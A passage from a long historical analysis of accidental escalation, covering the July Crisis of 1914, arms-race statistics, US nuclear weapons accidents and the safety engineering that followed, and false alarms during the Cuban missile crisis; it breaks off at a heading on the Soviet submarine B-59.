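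Germany gave its ally contradictory advice. At three in the morning on 30 July, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement. That afternoon, Moltke urged it to mobilise against Russia. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, compared the two messages and asked whether Moltke or Bethmann ran the government, according to a blog entry, *July 31st, 1914* (2014). Berchtold followed Moltke's advice.

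News of the Russian general mobilisation reached Berlin around noon on 31 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to halt its preparations and France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. On 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, and both Germany and France ordered general mobilisation.

Soon after the Kaiser signed the German order, his ambassador in London suggested in a telegram that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. By his own later account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said the deployment had taken a year's hard work to prepare, and changing it now would produce a disorganised crowd with guns and no supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had won the wars of 1866 and 1870, would have given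 him a different answer. The Kaiser ordered a halt to the advance into Luxembourg, but late that night he learned from a telegram from King George V that there was no British offer, and he told Moltke to go ahead. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war that night.

### Too little time, or a risk that leaders accepted

Barbara Tuchman gave the best-known version of the accidental reading in *The Guns of August* (1962), writing that statesmen tried to back away at the last moment but military timetables forced them into war. The historian James Joll was more cautious. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he thought that timetables alone did not cause the war, but that plans drawn up in advance left most governments with less freedom to act.

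This reading fits the definition of inadvertent escalation if Russia's leaders misjudged what their mobilisation would do. Mental Floss reports that they seemed to think Germany, too, could mobilise without going to war. They did not know the details of the German plan, so they could not know that their order would trigger it. If so, both general staffs did their work properly, and the danger came mainly from the combination of their plans.

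In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate how much of this is true. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that Russia's leaders were so innocent. They tried to keep their early preparations secret, which suggests they knew Germany might respond. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended using clever diplomacy to lull the enemy while the army got ready.

Trachtenberg also rejects the claim that soldiers disrupted diplomacy that was working well without them. Bethmann pressed Vienna to compromise only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, because until then he had thought Russia was bluffing. Trachtenberg agrees that the general mobilisation ended talks that might have succeeded. But the danger of war had also brought those talks about, and governments knew they were using it to put pressure on each other.

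German skill at intelligence added to the pressure. The army detected much of what Russia was trying to hide, and Trachtenberg thinks this explains the generals' demands for action better than a simple wish for war does. In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state similarly becomes less careful when it learns how close its rival is.

Germany's leaders also feared that their military position would worsen. Bethmann later said that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the army had told him that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later. Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France and Russia. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, worried that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate. In the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland replies that these parallels are misleading. He argues that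 Germany preferred a European war to a limited success against Serbia. In his view France and Russia mobilised only because they thought war was a few days away, so the order of the mobilisations is a distraction.

Copeland and Trachtenberg disagree about blame, but neither thinks governments went to war without deciding to. 1914-1918-online similarly concludes that most leaders in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one. The lack of time explains why the last attempts at a settlement failed, but is a weaker explanation of why leaders had taken that risk. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) blames those leaders' failings and miscalculations, not alliances or a warlike culture. In the terms used here, the leaders lacked judgement and restraint, while their railway officers had plenty of operational skill.

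### The case against accidental war

In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) challenges the idea that a crisis can spiral into a war that no one has decided to fight. He points out that modern research suggests even the First World War, supposedly the prime example, resulted from deliberate choices. Yet theories of deterrence, bargaining and mutual fear still assume that wars can begin by accident.

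The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey had reached the same view after examining nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, use his work to argue that the United States worries too much about mishaps with China. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. People died in both incidents, but neither brought a serious risk of war. Pottinger and Turpin, who want stronger deterrence over Taiwan, think leaders start wars when they are too optimistic about winning them, as in 1914. That example only partly fits, because Moltke and several of his colleagues doubted that they could win quickly. In May 1914 he told his Austrian counterpart that Germany was not superior to France.

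A related argument concerns pre-emption, which means attacking because one believes that the enemy is about to attack. It differs from preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. If fear in a crisis often caused wars, pre-emptive wars would be common. In a 1995 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that governments often hold back because attacking first makes a state look like the aggressor, which harms it politically.

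French policy in the last days of July supports him. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* recounts that Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that a chance clash would not make France look like the aggressor. France gave up some military advantage to prevent an accident, but Germany still declared war.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that stray shots often start wars, but weaker reasons to ignore the risk. Even if none of the 67 wars had begun by accident, 67 is a small sample. If an average of one war in 23 began that way, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 67. A count of wars also leaves out near misses and gives every war equal weight, although the first on Reiter's list killed an estimated twenty million people.

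Whether a war counts as accidental also depends on the definition. If a war is accidental only when nobody decides to fight, almost no war qualifies, because somebody has to order an army forward. Even the Japanese officers who seized the Manchurian city of Mukden in 1931 without their government's permission made a decision. In *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, Kapitonenko therefore considers the choice between accidental and deliberate war misleading. In July 1914 governments took many steps, often defensive ones, and each made it harder to back down.

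The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) put the problem better in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." But an accident can trigger a decision, so governments need to improve how they make decisions as well as prevent accidents. An accident is most dangerous when both sides believe that striking first brings a great advantage and each knows that the other believes it too. A government in that position cannot safely wait for better information, while one that can wait an hour without added risk has time to find out what happened.

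So armed forces that have many accidents may still be unlikely to start a war by accident, provided that they can survive an attack and hit back later. Forces that make few errors may also be likely to start one, and the armies of 1914 came close to this case because the German plan lost its value if Germany waited. Schelling's argument also explains why the incidents of 1999 and 2001 offer limited reassurance. Neither side then thought that the other was about to attack, so the incidents are weak evidence of what the same mishap would do at the height of a crisis.

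### What the statistics show

Politicians warned about the arms race even before the war. Early in 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said that excessive spending on armaments must end in catastrophe (Brose 2014, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*). Political scientists later studied whether arms races in general lead to war.

In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl tested the finding in 1983 and got a much weaker result.

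| Study | Disputes during an arms race | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Two differences in method explain much of the gap between Wallace's and Diehl's results. Wallace split large wars into pairs of countries, so the crisis of July 1914 could count as several arms races that each ended in war, while Diehl merged such cases. Wallace also combined the two sides' growth rates into one index, which could reach the threshold for an arms race even if only one side was arming quickly. Diehl required both sides to increase their spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. This left him with only 12 arms-race disputes, so his result proves little in either direction. Even if arms races made no difference, there would be about a one-in-four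 chance that three or more of the 12 became wars.

Susan Sample returned to the disagreement in 1997 and found that military build-ups on both sides did make disputes between major powers more likely to escalate, at least before the Second World War. Her study started from disputes, so it left out any arms race that had prevented one. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by starting from pairs of rival states, and found that those in an arms race had more disputes and wars. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races were more closely connected to war in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

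Most of this evidence suggests that arms races and wars tend to occur together, but it does not establish whether arms races cause wars. States arm when they expect to fight, so the danger of war may cause the arms race. A territorial dispute may also cause both. The Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, for example, alarmed Austria-Hungary and led Germany to enlarge its army again. They also left Austria-Hungary in the dispute with Serbia that set off the crisis of 1914. Historians cannot test whether that crisis would have led to war without the army laws.

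Stevenson's comparison of three similar land arms races in Europe offers a little evidence on whether arms races cause wars. Those of 1866–70 and 1910–14 ended in war, but the one of 1887–93 ended in a fairly stable balance between larger and better prepared armies, so an arms race alone was not enough to cause a war. Even if arms races do cause wars, they may do so by giving a state that is falling behind a reason to attack deliberately, which would not be an accident.

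### Carrying out a plan and changing it

Moltke was right that he could not improvise a new deployment on the evening of 1 August. But until 1913 the General Staff had kept an up-to-date plan for a large deployment in the east. Offended by the suggestion that his colleagues could not have coped, the railway officer Hermann von Staab published calculations in 1925 to show that they could have moved four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. Nobody tested this claim, and he had a professional reputation to defend. Turning east would still have meant war with Russia, but it might have kept Germany out of Belgium, whose invasion helped bring Britain into the war.

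Skill in carrying out a plan can make the plan harder to change. A timetable that uses every available train leaves none for anything else, and the more tightly officers schedule the trains, the more a late change disrupts. Flexibility slows mobilisation, because extra plans take staff time and trains held in reserve carry no troops on the first day. An army racing to be ready first therefore has little reason to prepare extra plans or hold back trains, although its government may need both in a crisis. In terms of the four-factor formula, the staffs had reduced the chance that a mobilisation would go wrong but raised the chance that one carried out correctly would lead to war.

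Political leaders still had some control, though. Bethmann held back German mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, against the wishes of his generals, so that Germany would seem to be defending itself. He was willing to lose time for a political purpose, which makes it hard to blame the timetable for everything. Governments and staffs had also chosen to maintain only one plan, but they did so in peacetime, when it seemed a technical matter.

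Austria-Hungary had the same problem with a less efficient army. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had one army he could send either south against Serbia or north-east against Russia, and he sent it south. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the staff could still have stopped or rerouted the trains up to a certain date without losing much time. When Conrad changed his mind on 31 July, his railway officers told him they could not turn the trains around without chaos. Mobilisation against Russia did not begin until 4 August. Most of the army travelled on to the Serbian front and later took other trains to the Russian one.

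## US nuclear weapons accidents and the safety engineering that followed

Schelling's reasoning favours a force that can survive an attack and hit back later. In the mid-1950s the United States was not sure it had one. The Soviet Union was acquiring hydrogen bombs, long-range bombers and ballistic missiles, and a surprise attack might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Those bombers belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), a part of the US Air Force known for strict discipline. SAC responded by keeping some of them loaded with nuclear weapons at all times, many beside runways and a few in the air.

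Strategic Air Command (1991) describes the practice in its official history of alert operations. Ground alert began in October 1957, with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes, and by July 1961 it covered half the bombers. Airborne alert began as a series of tests. In one, from March to June 1959, a single wing kept five B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. Each crew flew for 24 hours, and ten tankers refuelled them. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 alert missions, and at the end of each of the next five years it had between 9 and 12 B-52s in the air. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told Congress in 1959 that the programme must convince Khrushchev that he could not attack the United States "with impunity".

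In the four-factor formula, airborne alert lowered the chance that an uncaught error would lead to war (r), because a president who knew that some bombers would survive had less reason to react hastily to a false alarm. But twelve bombers on day-long missions make more than 4,000 flights a year with hydrogen bombs on board, so the number of occasions for an accident (N) rose steeply. A less skilled air force could not have kept up this schedule, so it would have had fewer such occasions.

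In early nuclear weapons, the fissile material sat in a separate capsule until the crew armed the bomb, so a crash before the capsule was inserted could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which have a built-in fissile core surrounded by conventional explosive. These were ready for immediate use, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, at worst, set off a nuclear explosion. In March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). That August, an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability approached zero.

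### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two multi-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Both were set to "safe". Engineers from Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, worked out what had happened inside each bomb.

The break-up of the aircraft set off steps in the first bomb that normally required a human decision. Lanyards pulled out the safing pins, a generator began supplying power, the parachute opened and the fuzing sequence started. The bomb landed nearly intact. An arming switch that was still set to "safe" prevented a detonation.

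The second bomb fell without its parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for the weapon to detonate. This bomb was not close to exploding, but it showed that a crash could move the same kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a memo that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light on the Time the U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports from the same memo that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. Jones also judged the bomb too unsafe for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded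 in North Carolina*. A low-voltage signal from the aircraft operated this kind of switch, and crossed wires might have sent that signal as the aircraft broke apart. The Nuclear Museum says experts still disagree about how close the bomb came to exploding.

The switch prevented an unintended detonation, as it was designed to. The other devices are more worrying because they failed together. If four safeguards each failed independently in one crash in a hundred, three or more would fail together in only about four crashes in a million, so a common cause is far more likely. The pins, the generator and the parachute were all triggered by the bomb leaving its aircraft and falling, which can happen in an accident as well as in an attack.

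The accident changed little at first. General Power had already proposed removing the lanyards in 1959, for operational reasons, and a programme to do so was under way when the aircraft crashed. Sandia's safety analysts asked for it to go faster, so they and Power agreed on this point. The flights continued, and Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, dates the start of the full-scale programme, Chrome Dome, to July 1961, six months after Goldsboro.

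### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker during refuelling near the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven crew members died and four survived. One of the B-52's four bombs sank in the Mediterranean, and the search for it took months. The conventional explosive went off in two of the other bombs according to SAC, or in all three according to the Archive, and spread plutonium over the area. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, and SAC shipped 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States.

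The conventional explosive detonated around a built-in core without causing a nuclear explosion, so the design of the bombs passed a severe test. The collision happened during a manoeuvre that SAC's crews had practised thousands of times and that every bomber needed to stay airborne for a day. By the end of 1966 the number of B-52s on airborne alert had dropped from 12 to 3.

Two years later a B-52 on one of the remaining flights crashed in Greenland. Thule Air Base had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the station stopped transmitting, SAC headquarters could not tell a breakdown from an attack, so SAC kept a B-52 circling above the base to report what had happened. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board the bomber, and it crashed on the ice of a nearby bay. Its four hydrogen bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. One crew member died.

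The political scientist Scott Sagan treats this crash as a central case in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 study of American nuclear weapons accidents, and points out how much depended on where the aircraft came down. If the bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at the same moment, just as it would in a Soviet attack. A nuclear detonation would have made the accident look even more like an attack. SAC had added the bomber as an independent check on the radar, but by flying it directly over the station with bombs on board, it had made it possible for a single accident to disable both.

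War would still have been unlikely, because officers could have asked other warning stations whether they saw missiles, and no missiles would have followed. But a 1959 Sandia study, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, had already warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the day after the bomber crashed at Thule. Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, and Danes were to vote in a national election less than 48 hours later. According to SAC's history, the two accidents alone would not have ended airborne alert. The flights had become too expensive, and missiles in underground silos could now survive an attack and be launched in response. On 21 April 1964 the number of intercontinental missiles on alert had caught up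 with the number of bombers on ground alert, and by the end of 1967 there were 955 such missiles. Much of the military reason for the flights had therefore disappeared before the crash.

### Can a well-run organisation avoid accidents?

Two theories make opposite predictions about an organisation like SAC. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which his theory rests. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time to step in. Perrow held that a system with both properties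 will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its staff. He argued that extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers developed high reliability theory by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with good safety records. They attributed these records to how the organisations worked. The blog entry *High reliability organizations* reproduces Sagan's summary of the conditions they identified, which include leaders who put safety first, backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and learning from mistakes.

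| Measure | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Independent backups catch each other's failures | Backups add hidden connections and may fail together |
| Authority on the spot | People who know the equipment can act quickly | A local fix can upset other parts of the system, which nobody on the spot can see |
| Training and culture | Drill and shared values produce safe behaviour | Crews cannot rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined |
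| Learning | Each mishap makes the next less likely | Unclear causes and fear of blame distort the lessons |

SAC was a promising case for high reliability theory because it had money, rigorous training and strong reasons to fear an accident. No American weapon had ever detonated by accident, so Sagan could not compare the theories by counting disasters. He searched formerly classified archives for close calls, including some from the Cuban missile crisis, and examined how the safety measures had worked in each. He concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), he gave three reasons: extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly in tightly coupled systems, and the interests of an organisation's members limit what it learns. He expected new nuclear states to run even greater risks.

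Goldsboro and Thule are both examples of the first reason, and SAC's official history is an example of the third. The history states that alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares. That statement omits the Goldsboro crash, although SAC published the history thirty years after it.

However, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses can show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. A search for close calls will also find some in any organisation that handles thousands of weapons for decades, so their number means little unless we also know how often nothing went wrong.

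Leveson and colleagues, who come mostly from engineering, object to both theories. Perrow classified nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, but both have had lower accident rates than this implies. Mining and oil refining, which he ranked lower, have had many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

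Another problem with high reliability theory is that its researchers chose organisations where safety was comparatively easy. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct errors. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm. Even the most junior sailor may stop a landing, but this works because stopping is nearly always safe. The sailor has no similar authority to start something dangerous.

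Leveson thinks both theories also confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every part worked as specified. When the landing legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that the software registered as a touchdown, and it shut down the engines too early. The lanyards at Goldsboro were reliable in the same sense, since they pulled out the pins when the bombs left the aircraft. SAC as a whole was extremely reliable at keeping armed bombers in the air, and those flights created the danger.

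Leveson and colleagues recommend removing hazards or separating parts of a system, and consider extra backups among the least effective and most expensive remedies. These design changes make accidents less inevitable than Perrow thought. But the researchers concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and efficiency is an advantage in an arms race. A bomber that can take off within 15 minutes needs its weapons on board and its crew nearby. Unloading the weapons would make the bomber safer but slower to launch, and SAC had created the alert force to launch quickly.

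### Always and never

American weapon designers had to build nuclear weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never work otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never requirement, and it is a severe form of the safety-performance tradeoff.

For example, suppose an arming circuit has several switches in series, all of which must close before the weapon can fire. Each closes correctly 99 per cent of the time when ordered and closes by mistake in 1 per cent of accidents. A weapon with one switch works 99 per cent of the time and detonates in one accident in a hundred, while a weapon with three works 97 per cent of the time and detonates in one accident in a million. The two extra switches lower reliability by two percentage points and make an accidental detonation ten thousand times less likely, but only if the switches fail independently. If one event can close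 all three, the extra switches make the weapon less reliable and hardly any safer.

In the 1959 study, Carlson accepted that designers had to compromise somewhat on safety to have useful weapons, and called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Power wrote the same month of "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. Sandia Corporation's 1961 follow-up report, *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, also sought a satisfactory balance between peacetime safety and operational use. But Carlson also argued that safety was in the military's interest, because a nuclear accident at home or in an allied country might lead to a public reaction that forced the armed forces to reduce their readiness.

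Three kinds of engineering were meant to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. The first, one-point safety, deals with fire and impact. A nuclear weapon explodes when conventional explosive all around the core goes off almost simultaneously and squeezes it evenly. In a crash, the explosive is likely to go off at one point first, and in a one-point-safe design the resulting lopsided blast does not produce a nuclear explosion. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a blast will produce a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. At Palomares, the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off on impact without causing a nuclear explosion.

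Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a disobedient officer cannot use it. Carlson had worried about sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions", and suggested simpler measures such as a lock on the cockpit arming switch or a war-peace switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces held many of them. Officers resisted the locks because they feared that a lock might jam or the code might arrive too late, so that a weapon would not "always" work when needed. SAC's bombers went without the locks for years.

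In the 1970s, Sandia developed a detonation-safety design to guard against stray electricity, the main worry at Goldsboro. The design began entering service in 1977. It encloses the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier that keeps current out. Current can enter only through strong links, switches that let it through only after a specific pattern of signals that crossed wires are extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier are weak links, parts the weapon needs to detonate. In a fire, they fail before the heat can defeat the strong links, leaving the weapon unusable. This reduces the reliance on independent backups, because the same fire that threatens the strong links disables the weak links first.

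That was sixteen years after Goldsboro. The delay was partly organisational. The armed services had been reluctant to give Carlson their accident data, and his call for one uniform safety policy was not fully met for decades. After Palomares and Thule, a review limited the acceptable risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's experts could not show that existing weapons met this limit, and for some accident conditions they could not even calculate how unsafe a weapon was.

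One option was to replace the whole stockpile, but senior officials preferred to commission more studies and wait for better weapons, arguing that no accidental detonation had ever happened. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the B28, the type of bomb that had broken up at Thule. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons remained a concern. Newer weapons also had flaws, including the Pershing II missile and the SRAM, a missile carried by bombers, according to another National Security Archive posting.

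The officials' argument was weak because the accident record is too short to confirm a one-in-a-million standard. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents and no full or partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of detonation, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no detonation in all 32. The evidence is weaker still, because in the early accidents the fissile capsule was often not in the bomb. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents of all kinds from 1950 to 1968. Even 1,200 independent trials without a detonation can rule out only a risk above about 0.25 per cent each, and most of those incidents were presumably far milder than a crash.

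### Why the accidents became rarer

The Pentagon's list shows a clear decline in accidents. The table compares the number of accidents with the size of SAC's bomber force, although a few of the accidents involved the Navy or missiles.

| Period | Accidents on the Pentagon's list | SAC bombers at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | 5 | 1,309 |
| 1956–60 | 15 | 1,735 |
| 1961–65 | 8 | 807 |
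| 1966–70 | 3 | 501 |
| 1971–80 | 1 | 406 |

The only accident on the official list after 1970 was the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in September 1980. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the official total grew from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and that it still omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. Only the accidents at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely, according to Reese, who compiled the Pentagon's summaries for a military medical course.

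The decline is too large to be due to chance. Air Force aircraft had 25 of these accidents between February 1950 and January 1968, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate there would have been about 17 more from 1969 to 1980, but the list has none.

Better weapon design cannot explain much of it either. A crash with a bomb on board is on the list however well the bomb is designed, so one-point safety and strong links reduce the chance that a crash ends in a nuclear explosion but not the number of crashes listed. In the formula, the engineers worked on m, the chance that nothing stops an error in time, while the list mostly reflects N, the number of occasions, and p, the chance that one goes wrong. The newest safety features also arrived after SAC had stopped flying armed bombers on alert.

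Ending airborne alert explains part of the decline, and SAC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If the number of B-52s in the air on 31 December was typical of each year, SAC flew about 22,000 day-long missions from 1961 to 1967, in addition to 6,000 earlier ones. At least three of these 28,000 missions, or about one in 9,000, ended in an accident with nuclear weapons on board (Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule). With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been three times higher or several times lower.

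If SAC had kept four bombers in the air, as it did in 1967, it could have expected about two more such accidents from 1969 to 1980. With twelve bombers, as in 1965, it could have expected about six. The end of airborne alert therefore accounts for roughly an eighth to a third of the 17 aircraft accidents that did not happen.

Most of the rest probably reflects other reductions in exposure. The worst years on the list came before airborne alert was a regular programme. Eight of the 15 accidents from 1956 to 1960 involved the B-47, a medium bomber. SAC had 1,366 B-47s in 1959, 114 in 1965 and none in 1966. The Department of Defense notes that most of the aircraft accidents happened on airborne alert or on ferry flights, which moved weapons from place to place. As missiles took over from bombers, aircraft needed to carry fewer weapons. Flying also became safer, but the available figures do not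 separate the effect of safer flying from that of fewer flights.

SAC's skill probably made each flight safer than it would have been in another air force. One accident in 9,000 day-long missions with mid-air refuelling is a good record for the 1960s. But SAC flew 4,000 missions a year, and at that rate an accident with hydrogen bombs happened about every two years. The United States could give up those missions because its missiles now provided the second-strike capability that had depended on the bombers. Missiles in silos carry little risk of a crash, but nobody can recall them after launch, so the quality of the warning that leaders act on became more important.

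## The Cuban missile crisis: accidents during a nuclear alert

SAC still relied mostly on bombers when it used its alert system in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and on 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed them. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October, later known as Black Saturday, Khrushchev offered to withdraw them if the United States withdrew similar missiles from Turkey. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would end the blockade, promise not to invade Cuba and remove its missiles from Turkey, provided that the removal from Turkey stayed secret. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would dismantle the missile sites.

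The alert went well. Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2, on an American readiness scale that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. By 24 October it had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike the Soviet Union, according to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. It kept 65 armed bombers in the air at all times and stayed on high alert until 24 November. But between 25 and 28 October, at least six incidents could have led to fighting that neither leader wanted.

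### From the bear to the false missile

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a black bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake sounded the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. Sagan told Racket that the pilots there believed an attack had begun and started their engines. Their aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and their superiors had told them there would be no practice alerts. The base commander telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander then had to drive onto the runway to stop the aircraft. If the fighters had taken off, they might have met American bombers whose routes SAC had not fully shared with them.

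At four in the morning on 26 October 1962, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The launch was a routine test planned before the crisis, but airmen had since been fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. Nobody caught the error of letting the test go ahead, and senior leaders in Washington did not know about it, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Wright, 2015) points out that Soviet observers could have noticed the warheads and taken the launch for the start of an attack. The Soviet Union had no satellite to detect missile launches at the time, and this gap in its warning system may have made both countries safer that morning.

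On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, a mission unconnected with Cuba. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and around noon Washington time he strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet far east. Soviet fighters took off from two bases but could not shoot him down. Two American F-102 fighters set out to escort him home. Their squadron had replaced its conventional missiles with nuclear ones on reaching DEFCON 3, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Wright says the pilots could decide for themselves whether to fire the nuclear missiles.

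National Security Archive (2008) reports that SAC could follow Maultsby by listening to Soviet air-defence radio traffic but could not tell him so because this ability was secret. Navigators told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He left Soviet airspace, ran out of fuel and glided to an airstrip in Alaska. His unit's official history describes the flight as "100 per cent successful". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned of the flight more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had entered Soviet airspace. He cancelled all such flights and recalled a second U-2 that was already on its way to the Pole.

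Also on 27 October, two Soviet missiles shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the historian Serhii Plokhy uses Soviet officers' memories to describe how this happened. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them. Anderson spent more than an hour photographing missile sites. Pliyev, who was ill and had not slept, was resting and out of reach. His deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, feared that Washington would have the photographs within hours and gave the order to fire. The next day the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), told Pliyev in a telegram that he had been "too hasty".

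On 28 October radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite rose over the horizon where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. The operators rechecked their data, which seemed to confirm the attack. According to Wright, they should have been told about the satellite, but the office responsible was busy with the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the reading were not operating. Two safeguards failed together, as normal accident theory predicts. The air defence command realised the alarm was false when nothing exploded in Florida. It could wait because a single missile could not have destroyed the American ability to retaliate, which SAC's alert had made more secure.

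### How close B-59 came to firing

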